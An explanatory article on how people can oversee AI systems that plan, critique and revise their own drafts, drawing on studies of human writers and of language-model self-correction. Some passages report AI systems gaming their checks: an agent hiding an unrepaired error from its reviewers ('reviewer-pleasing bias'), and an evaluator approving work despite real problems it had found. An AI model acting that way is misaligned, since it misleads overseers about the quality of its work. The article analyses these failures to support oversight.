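# Oversight of AI systems that plan, critique and revise their own outputs

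## The loop of planning, drafting, critique and revision

Many AI systems now revise their work before a person sees it. A coding agent, or a system that searches for mathematical proofs, may write a plan and a draft, then repeatedly look for faults in the draft and rewrite it, sometimes for hours. The repeated sequence of draft, critique and revision is the revision loop. People write in a similar way, and psychologists have modelled human writing as planning, drafting and reviewing since the early 1980s.

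The loop still needs an overseer, a person or separate system responsible for catching the faults that the loop introduces or fails to fix. An overseer rarely has time to read everything the system writes during a long run, so it helps to know what each step does and what it produces.

### A small example

Suppose a clinic gives an agent a table of appointments and asks what share of its patients came back within 30 days. The agent writes a plan and a draft. A second model then compares the draft with the task and the plan, without opening the table.

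| Step | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Task | x | Report the share of patients seen who came back within 30 days. |
| Plan | p | Each row is one patient. Count those who came back, work out the share, write it up. |
| First draft | y₀ | The table lists 1,200 patients, of whom 240 missed their appointment. 144 came back within 30 days, or 12%. |
| Round 1, verdict | v₁ | Revise. |
| Round 1, feedback | f₁ | The task asks about patients seen. The draft divides by all 1,200, including 240 who never came. Divide by 960. |
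| Second draft | y₁ | Of the 960 patients seen, 144 came back within 30 days, or 15%. |
| Round 2, verdict | v₂ | Accept. |

The model that writes and rewrites is the generator. The model that judges a draft is the critic, and it may return a verdict, a score or written feedback (some papers call it a verifier, evaluator or judge). Either can also be a role that one model takes on for part of the run. In round r the critic reads the previous draft and returns a verdict and feedback:

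(vᵣ, fᵣ) = critic(x, p, yᵣ₋₁)

If the verdict is to revise, the generator writes the next draft:

yᵣ = generator(x, p, yᵣ₋₁, fᵣ)

The loop ends when the critic accepts a draft or after a maximum of R rounds. The trace is everything the loop writes while producing its output, including plans, reasoning, drafts and critiques. The clinic receives only y₁ unless somebody opens the trace.

### Self-Refine

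*SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the loop its early standard form. A single language model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and revises it using that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The method has no planning step and needs no extra training. The feedback prompt contains only the task and the current draft, while the revision prompt also contains every earlier draft and critique, so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The loop stops when the feedback includes a stop signal or after four rounds, and the latest draft becomes the output.

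The method calls for feedback that identifies the faulty part and proposes a change. In one of the paper's examples, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The feedback identifies the slow loop and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which the revision uses.

Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The average gain over a single draft was about 20 percentage points. The GPT-4 scores were as follows.

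| Task | One draft | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Solving maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence that covers up to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |

The average needs careful reading because it mixes different measures. For dialogue, people or GPT-4 chose between the two versions, and the refined reply won about three comparisons in four. For maths, the score is the share of problems solved, and the loop barely raised it because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good, which left the generator with nothing to fix. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain on maths rose above 5 points.

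Other results in the paper also point to the critic as the weak part. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 code and maths cases where the loop had failed to improve the draft. The feedback misplaced the error in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The generator mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

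### Where such loops run in 2026

Coding agents now offer the loop as an ordinary feature. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can set a goal such as "all tests pass". According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a small separate model checks the goal after each turn and returns a verdict (not yet met, met or impossible) with a reason, which guides the next turn. Anthropic also runs a team of reviewing agents on nearly every code change its own engineers propose. The share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. A person still decides whether to approve each change.

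Research agents run several of these loops in sequence. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces machine learning papers and has a different critic at most stages. One critic judges whether an idea is novel, another whether an experiment beats the existing method, and a later one whether the manuscript scores well enough in a simulated peer review. The system improved on the published human method for 86 of the 107 papers it started from.

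*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Rethlas, a system in which one agent writes a proof as a chain of lemmas and another referees it until no critical errors or gaps remain. On an unsolved question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 running inside Rethlas produced a proof in 44 minutes, while the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, produced an incorrect one. *Turing Agent* (2026) lists several other systems that use the same cycle of proof, critique and revision, and some groups now train models specifically for a role in it.

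### Choices in the design

These systems follow the same basic loop, but their differences affect both output quality and what an overseer can learn from the trace.

In self-critique, the same model generates the work and critiques it. While building a loop that writes whole applications, Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was still lenient, but Anthropic found it far easier to make that evaluator sceptical than to make the generator self-critical. Even a separate reviewing model usually comes from the same family as the model that wrote the work, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), so the skill being audited can also be used to game the audit.

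Separate critics differ in whether they share the generator's context, meaning the conversation that led to the draft. The model that checks goals in Claude Code reads the whole conversation. The referee in Rethlas starts in a fresh context for every submission and sees only the proof and its references, while the author agent keeps its full history. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends a code reviewer with fresh context, because the main agent's reasoning cannot influence it.

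The measured benefit of reviewing in a fresh session is less clear than the advice suggests. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under different conditions. It scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to show a difference.

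External feedback is information about a draft from outside the model, such as test results, a proof checker's output or a reference answer. A second language model that only rereads the draft does not provide it. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a proof-search system whose verifier has no tools and can only reread the draft, so the system's results remain candidates until a person or a formal system checks them. The evaluator in Anthropic's application builder gets external feedback by clicking through the running program as a user would. Claude Code's goal checker is an intermediate case because it runs nothing itself but can read the results of tests that the generator has run.

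External feedback catches only the errors it covers. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, will compile a proof that relies on an axiom the task does not allow. The system in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) therefore also restricts the axioms and compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy. Anthropic's evaluator missed bugs in deeply nested features that it had not tested thoroughly.

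Revision can also happen inside one long stretch of reasoning. In its simplest mode, Claude Code makes a change, checks it, repeats if necessary and then answers, all within one turn, and the model decides when it has finished. In that case y₀ may not exist as a separate document, and an overseer gets one long text that mixes drafting, critique and correction. When revision takes separate turns, an overseer can see where each draft and critique begins and ends, and can compare y₀ with y₁ directly.

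Finally, the rounds may run out before the critic accepts anything. In that case, ScientistTwo's general scheme discards the candidate. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that marks the work as unfinished and warns the user. Self-Refine returns the latest draft, so an overseer who sees only that draft cannot tell whether the critic approved it or the rounds ran out.

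### Overseeability

Overseeability is how reliably, and with how much effort, an overseer can find consequential faults from what the system shows. The closest concept in the research literature is monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) follows Guan and colleagues in defining it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". Such a monitor checks for something specified in advance, for example whether an agent cheated on a coding task. The clinic's overseer has to find whatever is wrong in the time available, without being told what to look for.

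A revision loop helps oversight by producing more written work to inspect. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that longer chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are generally easier to monitor. Drafts and critiques can also contain useful information that the final output lacks. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave Zheng and colleagues' system an open problem in group theory, and it returned a proof that its own reviewer had marked as flawed. Lackenby saw a clever strategy in the rejected draft, read the reviewer's objection and realised he knew how to fill the gap. He needed both documents, which a system that showed only accepted work would have withheld.

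Critiques can also show that an evaluator's verdict was wrong. A developer at Anthropic read an evaluator's logs and found early runs in which the evaluator had identified real problems, argued that they did not matter much and approved the work.

But the loop also changes which faults survive. The critic accepts a draft when it finds nothing serious in it, so the faults left in an accepted output are mostly ones the critic misses. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 draft reports each contain one obvious fault and one subtle fault. In each round, the critic has an independent 80% chance of catching the obvious fault and a 5% chance of catching the subtle one, and the generator repairs whatever is caught. After three rounds, about one obvious fault remains (100 × 0.2³ = 0.8), along with about 86 subtle ones (100 × 0.95³). The reports have improved, but an overseer who skims for careless slips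 as a sign that a report needs a closer read will now find almost none, although most of the reports are still wrong. Assuming independent rounds probably also overstates how many faults are repaired, since a critic that misses a fault once may well miss it again.

Revision can also make an error harder for the critic to detect without fixing it. Zheng and colleagues found that when an agent could not repair a flawed argument, the pressure to satisfy the reviewers sometimes led it to produce a version with an error the reviewers no longer detected. They call this reviewer-pleasing bias and describe it as relatively rare. People can also find such arguments hard to untangle, and mathematicians' tendency to take clean typesetting as a sign of rigour adds to the difficulty.

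The rules of a loop can introduce a fault. Rethlas requires its author agent to quote every outside theorem in full. In the algebraic groups proof, the theorem it needed came from a copyrighted book, so the agent cited a survey article instead. The survey's version of the theorem did not include the part that the proof relied on.

Accepted work can therefore still contain errors after repeated checking. Liu reports that OSVerify, a stricter checker from his own group of collaborators, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had been through the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had found none.

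The clinic's report has a fault of this sort. Its table has one row per appointment, not one per patient. The 960 attended appointments belong to 800 people, of whom 104 came back within 30 days, so the right answer is 13%. The critic compared the draft with the task and the plan, but the plan contains the same mistake, so the accepted report is consistent throughout. An overseer could find the error in a minute or two by reading the first line of the plan with the table open beside it, but nothing in the final report would prompt them to do so.

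## How human writers detect problems and revise

The clinic's critic approved a wrong figure because the draft matched a plan that contained the same error. People also miss errors this way, and psychologists studied how writers find and fix faults long before language models could write. Their research helps explain why checking a draft against its plan can fail, and why the problems a writer notices can be a poor guide to what a revision changes.

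### Planning, translating and reviewing

In *A Cognitive Model of the Writing Process in Adults*, Hayes and Flower (1983) asked expert and novice student writers at Carnegie Mellon University to think aloud while they wrote. In a typical session, a student sat in a quiet office with a tape recorder running, opened an envelope containing a topic and an intended audience, and wrote for about an hour. The researchers then analysed the transcript together with the student's notes and essay.

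Their model divides writing into three processes. In planning, the writer recalls useful material, organises it and sets goals. In translating, the writer turns that material into sentences. In reviewing, the writer reads the text and edits it.

These processes do not have to happen in order. Editing can interrupt any of the others, and one edit can start the whole sequence again. In one case, a writer's first draft opened with two sentences that a reader could not have connected. The writer added a short explanation between them, and the second sentence became the seventh.

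Hayes and Flower describe editing as a set of rules, each with a condition and an action. The condition specifies a kind of text and a fault to look for, and the action fixes the fault. For example, if a writer is producing formal sentences and one starts with a lower-case letter, the rule is to capitalize it. The rule does not apply when the writer is only making notes. On this account, a writer can overlook a fault because no rule covers it or because the relevant rule is not active at the time.

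Writers also differ in when they review. Some perfect each sentence before starting the next, while others write a whole draft first. A model that corrects itself during one long stretch of reasoning is closer to the first group, and an AI system that critiques only complete drafts resembles the second.

### How a wrong goal survives review

While planning, a writer recalls standards for judging the text as well as material to put in it. For example, a writer might say "Better keep it simple" after thinking about the audience. In the model, goal-setting stores these criteria and editing applies them later. During reviewing, the writer also checks for grammatical faults, inaccurate meaning, and parts of the plan that the text doesn't cover.

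If a writer's goal is wrong, checking the draft against that goal can fail to reveal the error, however often the check is repeated. Suppose a writer wrongly believes that the readers are specialists. A draft full of unexplained terms meets the writer's goal, so it will pass every check against that goal. Hayes and Flower do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their model, in which writers edit using criteria they set during planning.

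For the same reason, further rounds of checking the clinic's report against its plan would not have exposed the mistake.

In 1987 Hayes, Flower and colleagues published a later version of the model in which writers can evaluate the plan as well as the text. They concluded that the real advantage of expert writers is probably that they give more attention to evaluating and revising their plans.

The evidence for the 1983 model is limited. Hayes and Flower developed it from many transcripts but formally tested it on only one, which they chose because the writer gave unusually clear signs of what he was doing. They divided about half of that transcript into 458 segments. The two researchers independently judged which writing process each of 170 statements about the essay's content came from, and agreed on 144 (85%). But they did not test the model's account of how editing works, which is the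 part that matters most for oversight. They also acknowledged that writers often describe what they are doing incompletely or ambiguously.

The researchers gave 41 of the statements, shuffled and without context, to two other people, who agreed with one researcher's classification 67% and 77% of the time. Sixteen of the 22 disagreements concerned editing. For instance, the remark "I guess all elements are low level" is recognisable as an edit only beside the phrase it criticises, "even low level elements of writing". Critiques in an AI system's trace may be similarly hard to interpret without the draft.

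The writer's announcements were not always reliable either. At segment 117 he said it was time to reread and organise his material, but rereading kept prompting new ideas and edits, so he did little organising until segment 153. An overseer who relied on that announcement would have been wrong about what he did next.

### Compare, diagnose, operate

In 1983 the education researchers Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia described revision as three steps: compare, diagnose and operate. The writer compares the text with what it was meant to say, works out the cause of any mismatch, and then changes the text. Becker explains in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes* that the comparison is difficult because most writers read the version in their heads instead of the words on the page.

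Comparing corresponds to detection, or noticing that a draft has an error, and operating corresponds to repair, or producing a version without it. Diagnosing an error requires both locating it and recognising what kind of problem it is.

A writer who notices a mismatch between the text and the intention behind it can keep the text and change the intention. An AI system could similarly rewrite its plan to fit its draft. The two would then agree, and an overseer would need the earlier plan to see that the goal had changed.

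Scardamalia and Bereiter tested the procedure with ninety children in the fourth, sixth and eighth grades (roughly ages 9 to 14). After each sentence, a child chose one of eleven ready-made evaluations, explained the choice, picked one of six tactics and tried to revise the sentence. Becker reports that 74% of the children thought the procedure made writing easier, but their revisions usually did not improve the text.

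The children were weakest at diagnosis. They mostly chose suitable evaluations, but only the eighth-graders, on average, could give an appropriate reason for their choice. The procedure ensured that the children completed every step, but it could not give them the knowledge to do each one well. An AI system can likewise complete every step of a revision loop without improving its draft.

In another experiment, support with diagnosis did improve students' diagnoses, according to Becker. Sixth- and twelfth-graders read essays and marked problems in green if they knew exactly what was wrong and in red if they were unsure. They then chose from 13 cards with comments such as "Incomplete idea" and suggested revisions. They did not rewrite the essays, so the experiment did not test whether they could then write a better version.

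The same researchers also tried to improve students' planning by giving them cards whenever they paused, with prompts to continue with their ideas or reconsider a decision. The students showed more reflective thinking, particularly when an experimenter handed them the cards, but their writing did not improve in quality. A trace in which an AI system repeatedly questions its own decisions is therefore weak evidence that its output is good.

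### Experts removed more problems than they detected

The most useful result for oversight comes from *Detection, Diagnosis, and the Strategies of Revision*, which Flower, Hayes and colleagues published in 1986. They compared how students, teachers and professional writers revised a letter about taking part in college sports. A college coach had written it for a colleague, and the participants had to turn it into a handout for first-year students. The researchers had planted problems in the letter.

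Becker reports that the expert writers detected only 58% of the planted problems, but that 91% of them were gone when the experts finished revising.

For every 100 planted problems, then, the experts detected 58 and left 9 in the text. Even if they fixed all 58, another 33 disappeared without being detected, more than three-quarters of the 42 they had missed.

Flower and colleagues gave two reasons for the gap, which they called precedence and density. Precedence means that a writer who finds a problem affecting the whole text prioritizes it and stops looking for smaller ones. Density means that when a text has many problems, rewriting it takes less effort than fixing them one by one. In both cases the writer replaces sentences without examining each fault in them.

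The study's method may account for part of the gap. Flower and colleagues relied on think-aloud records, so a writer who silently replaced a clumsy phrase could appear to have missed it. The task also encouraged rewriting, because a letter between two colleagues needs different content and a different tone to serve as a student handout. Writers would probably have removed many of its sentences anyway. The gap might be much smaller for someone correcting a contract, where most of the wording has to stay.

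### Rewriting and revising

Flower and colleagues distinguished two revision strategies. In "detect and rewrite", the writer notices that something is wrong and rewrites the passage without working out exactly what the problem is. In "diagnose and revise", the writer identifies the kind of problem and chooses a suitable fix.

Rewriting requires less analysis, but the writer has to plan and compose new text at the same time, which can overload working memory. Revising depends on knowing many kinds of problem and how to deal with them. Becker reports that novices tended to rewrite because they expected it to be easier. Experts knew of more options, including ignoring a problem, returning to it later, fixing it at once or rewriting everything.

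The students in the 1986 study had more trouble than the experts detecting the planted problems, and they added many new ones as they rewrote the letter. By contrast, rewriting let the experts remove problems they had not identified.

The clinic's first draft could have gone through either kind of revision. The critic diagnosed the problem: the draft had divided by the wrong number of patients and should use 960. The generator could fix that by changing a few words and figures, and an overseer could check each change against the critique. If the critic had instead called the paragraph unconvincing and asked for another attempt, a complete rewrite might have corrected the denominator, but it might also have miscopied the 144 returning patients or left out the missed appointments, and the critique would mention none of these changes.

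A list of detected problems understates what a rewrite changes. Of every 91 planted problems that disappeared when the experts rewrote the letter, at least 33 were missing from the list. The students introduced new problems while rewriting, which a list made beforehand could not have included. An overseer has to compare the two versions to know what a rewrite changed, even when the critique was accurate.

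The number of changes is not a reliable measure either. In 1981 Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte proposed classifying changes by their effect on meaning. Some changes, such as paraphrases, preserve the meaning. Others alter it slightly but would not affect a summary of the text. The most important ones would change the summary.

Faigley and Witte compared inexperienced student writers, advanced students and expert adults, with six people in each group. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes. The experts made fewer changes than the advanced students, but when they revised the inexperienced students' essays, they made more changes that would alter a summary of the essay. The groups were too small to estimate these differences precisely.

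The classification is still useful. Correcting 12% to 15% in the clinic's report changes one digit but would alter any summary of the report, while rewording every other sentence might not. Few changes can also mean that most of the revision happened earlier. Writers can revise a sentence in their heads before writing it down, and a model can do something similar in its reasoning before its first draft.

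### From detection to correction

The experts who revised the coach's letter corrected more problems than they detected, but Bartlett found in 1982 that both skilled and less skilled writers detected more problems, such as ambiguous references, than they corrected. The type of task may explain some of the difference. Someone who notices an unclear "she" has to find a specific repair, while someone who replaces a whole paragraph may remove the unclear word without noticing it.

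A writer may leave an error in place because they do not know how to correct it or because they have not noticed it. Plumb and colleagues (1994), in *Error-Correction in Text*, tried to separate these explanations by having high school and college students work on two texts with planted errors under three conditions. Both age groups had trouble mainly with detecting errors, and they knew how to correct errors they had failed to find.

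Detection and repair both seem to improve with age. In the first experiment in *Children's Revision of Textual Flaws* (2010), children revised passages containing planted errors in meaning and in surface features. Second-graders revised a third of the errors, while fourth- and fifth-graders revised three-quarters. The errors in meaning were not especially difficult. However, the passages were short and presented as submissions to a class newspaper, so the result may not apply to an error of meaning that runs through a long document.

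Plumb and colleagues suggested three possible reasons why students had not used what they knew. They might have had few strategies for finding errors, lacked motivation or misunderstood the task. The last would be the easiest to correct, since a teacher could explain the task differently.

### Changing how students define revision

Students often have a narrow idea of revision. According to the online writing guide Writing Commons, *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (Sommers, 1980) compared twenty students with twenty professional writers. The students tended to think of revision as rewording, and mainly asked themselves whether they could find a better word or phrase. A student who works this way may never consider whether the argument makes sense.

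In *Redefining Revision for Freshmen*, Wallace and Hayes (1991) tested whether a short lesson could change how first-year college students revise. Two groups revised a text supplied by the experimenters. One group was first taught for eight minutes to revise globally, that is, to improve the text as a whole. The other group was told only to make the text better. Judges rated the instructed group's revisions as significantly better and found significantly more global changes in them. The benefit was spread across the group rather than limited to a few students.

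The experiment shows that students could do more than they did when the instruction was vague. The eight-minute lesson may have worked by changing their idea of the task, as Wallace and Hayes intended, but it could also have taught them new techniques.

A follow-up, *Better Revision in Eight Minutes?* (Wallace, Hayes and colleagues, 1996), found a limit to the effect. In the first experiment, students revised their own drafts of college application letters, and the drafts improved more when students were prompted to revise globally. The second experiment used the same task with students with low verbal scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, and the prompt did not improve their revisions.

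An AI critic's instructions also define its task. A critic asked only to improve a report may concentrate on its wording, and a more specific request could direct it to the method or the data. But a more specific request may not be enough, because in the 1996 result clearer instructions did not help students who probably lacked the skills to follow them. An overseer would need to test whether a critic can find the type of fault its instructions mention.

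### Errors in one's own text

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether writers miss errors in their own text that another reader would catch. Writers often say that their own mistakes are the hardest to see. This would follow if they read the version in their heads instead of the text on the page, as Bereiter and Scardamalia's account suggests.

In one experiment, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life and proofread an essay 20 minutes later. The errors included wrong words, such as "student like" for "student life". Students found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others. But they did better on another person's essay if they had first read a correct version of it, so some familiarity helped. A second experiment, with a two-week interval, suggested that students did worse on their own essays because they were extremely familiar with the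 text, not because they had written it.

Later researchers had difficulty reproducing the effect. In the first of two eye-tracking experiments, people were no worse at proofreading their own writing than other people's. In the second, participants studied their own texts to become overly familiar with them, but the researchers found only a weak difference that was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment in *Children's Revision of Textual Flaws*, fifth-graders revised a relatively high share of both their own errors and errors the experimenters had inserted, but they revised their own somewhat less often. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a child's own errors may be harder to correct. For example, a child who misspells a word may not know the correct spelling, while an inserted misspelling may be of a word the child knows well.

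These results modestly support the advice to leave a draft for a while or ask someone else to read it. They provide little evidence about mistaken plans, because most of the errors in the proofreading experiments were in individual words. A colleague who received only the clinic's plan and final report could still miss the error.

A human writer's memory of the intended meaning also has only a partial counterpart in a language model. The closest is the text already in the model's context, including the plan, the reasoning and any earlier drafts. A developer can remove that text by starting a fresh context, whereas a writer has to wait for the memory to fade. But the same model in a fresh context still has the same training, and may accept an error for the same reason it made it. Researchers who adapt experiments on human writers to models therefore have to separate the effect of seeing the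 earlier text from the effect of using the same model twice.

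## How language models find, locate and repair errors

The studies of human writers separated noticing a problem from fixing it. Researchers have similarly divided correction by language models into detecting an error, locating it and repairing it. A revision loop can fail at any of these steps, and each kind of failure leaves different evidence in the trace.

### A worked example

Suppose the clinic wants to write to the 240 people who missed their appointments. Printing costs £1.50 a letter with a 10% discount, and delivery adds £20, so the right total is £344. A model writes this draft:

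| Step | Draft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 240 letters at £1.50 cost £360. |
| 2 | The 10% discount is £30. |
| 3 | £360 − £30 = £330. |
| 4 | With delivery, the total is £350. |

The mistake is in step 2, where the discount should be £36. Steps 3 and 4 calculate correctly from the wrong figure, and whether they count as errors is debatable. For this reason, *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of error-finding in mathematics, defines location as naming the earliest wrong step, or concluding that every step is right.

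If detection fails, the model approves the draft, even though it could have found and corrected step 2 if someone had told it that the total was wrong. If location fails, the model detects that the total is wrong but attributes the error to step 4, applies the discount to the delivery charge as well and answers £342. If repair fails, the model identifies step 2 and changes the discount to £36, but miscalculates £360 − £36 as £334 and answers £354.

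If the model fails to detect an error, the trace contains only an approval. If it detects the error but fails to locate it, the trace contains a correct warning with a wrong explanation. If it locates the error but fails to repair it, the trace contains a correct diagnosis, which an overseer could use to fix the total by hand.

A model can also reach £344 without finding the error, by ignoring the draft and recalculating the cost. The expert writers who rewrote the coach's letter removed many problems this way. A corrected answer therefore doesn't prove that the model found the error.

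### The early debate

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models could correct their reasoning without outside information. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, where many of the wrong options looked plausible, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

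Earlier papers had reported gains on similar tasks, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The loop ended as soon as an answer was right, so the model could correct wrong answers without any risk of changing right ones. GPT-4's accuracy on the maths problems rose to 97.5% under that rule, but a system in ordinary use has no answer key.

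Other gains from revision came from weak first prompts. One Self-Refine task was to write a sentence containing a long list of concepts, and revision appeared to help a great deal. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the first prompt, a single draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, examined the stage at which correction fails. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first error, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right location (or correctly reported no error) only 52.9% of the time. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were.

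The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location of the error, and it replaced the faulty step and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was random. More than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location, so the result's frequent summary, "models cannot find errors but can fix them", overstates how well they fix them.

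Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no major work in which prompting alone let a model correct its own answers on general tasks under fair conditions. Correction worked when models had reliable external feedback, when they had been trained on large amounts of feedback data, or when an answer split into parts that were easy to check, such as a list of politicians born in New York. They concluded that the bottleneck was producing reliable feedback, since models could usually act on it once they had it.

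### Why good drafts are risky to revise

Whether revision raises accuracy depends partly on how many answers were right beforehand. Let a be the share of answers that were right, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that it breaks. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Revision improves accuracy only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of answers that are right before revision, r is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h is the share of right answers that it breaks. For revision to help, a model that is right 90% of the time has to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks right ones.

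*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applied this accounting to 29 open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved 17.4% of the GSM8K problems. Revision fixed 35% of its wrong answers and broke 19% of its right ones, raising accuracy by 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 89% of the yes-or-no reading questions in BoolQ correctly. Revision also fixed 35% of its wrong answers and broke only 5% of its right ones, yet accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

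Across the models Zhang tested, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. On BoolQ, more forceful instructions to switch answers made models change more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, so making a critic more sceptical can introduce errors.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so they can check and revise their work without being asked. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) examined what eight of these models did after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. More than 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checking took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

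Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on solutions with different amounts of checking. Training on more checking raised final accuracy by about 4 points, almost entirely because the models' first answers improved. They did not count corrections a model made before first stating an answer, so the study probably understates how much reasoning models correct themselves.

Explicitly asking a model to reconsider its answer can improve accuracy, but the effect varies by task. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such a request raised accuracy on maths problems from 32.2% to 40.6%, with about ten times as many answers changing from wrong to right as from right to wrong. On crosswords the gain was under half a percentage point. *RealCritic* (2025) found that self-critique raised the average score of o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by 3.3 points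 across eight benchmarks, but lowered its score by 23 and 28 points on two sets of mainly science questions. The 2023 finding that self-correction makes reasoning worse is therefore no longer a safe general rule, but it is also unsafe to assume that self-correction helps.

In late 2025, models were still worse at locating errors than at detecting them. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that leading models had written to olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 scored 89.5 at judging whether a whole solution was right, but 69.7 at finding the first error. The older GPT-4.1 scored 33.6 and 21.3. The weaker models approved nearly every step, which the scoring penalises.

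Newer models have since outperformed GPT-5, but the gap is a reason to trust a critic's verdict more than its explanation. Dividing reasoning into separate steps can narrow the gap. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that this helped models, particularly larger ones, locate their own errors.

### What test results add

Test results are an easy-to-get source of external feedback on programs. Xie, Chen and colleagues measured how much this feedback helps in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters, wrote programs for difficult competition problems and revised each program once. The figures below are percentages of all problems.

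| Feedback for the revision | Success | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 7.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Self-critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Self-critique using test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Trained critic without test results | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

The paper's text defines the last two columns as shares of the initially wrong and initially right programs, but the numbers add up only as shares of all problems (7.88 + 2.30 − 1.82 = 8.36). This makes the damage easy to underestimate, because only 7.88% of the programs were initially right. Self-critique broke 23% of those and fixed 2.5% of the wrong ones.

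When the model could use test results in its critique, it broke none of the correct programs and fixed more of the incorrect ones. The tests showed which programs already passed, so the critique could recommend leaving them unchanged. Raw test results helped less, and the generator still broke some working programs, which suggests that putting the results into words was useful.

Xie and colleagues also trained a separate critic, called CTRL, to do without test results. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on critiques written with the results available. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the critic wrote several critiques of one program, the generator made a revision from each, and tests scored every revision as a pass or a fail. Training favoured critiques whose revisions scored above the group's average. After one revision, the trained critic matched the success rate of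 self-critique with test results. After three, success reached 15.15%. (Other developers train critics with reference solutions instead.)

Reinforcement learning improved the critic's advice much more than its ability to tell passing programs from failing ones. After fine-tuning alone, the critic's advice fixed 3.52% of programs and broke 3.03%, and the success rate was 8.36%, the same as with ordinary self-critique. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 11.76%, but the critic's score for distinguishing passing from failing programs rose only from 68.6 to 69.1. The critic also prompted larger rewrites than self-critique did, so an overseer has more changes to check.

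A second attempt can also succeed by luck. To control for this, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared retries with and without feedback. Small coding models had up to eight more attempts at each problem they failed. In one condition, they saw only the original task again. In the others, they also saw their failed program, with either the test output or only a notice that the program was wrong.

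The smallest model solved 74.9% of problems when it started afresh and 68.8% when it saw its failed program, with or without the test output. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, did about equally well in all conditions. Adding the test output to a bare notice of failure made no measurable difference at any size. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh.

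These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and seeing the failed program hurt less as first attempts improved. Still, the useful part of the feedback in this experiment was error detection, because the tests determined when to try again and when to stop. Xie and colleagues' table has no condition in which the model rewrites failed programs from scratch, so some of the gain from test results may be luck.

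### Do stronger models make harder errors?

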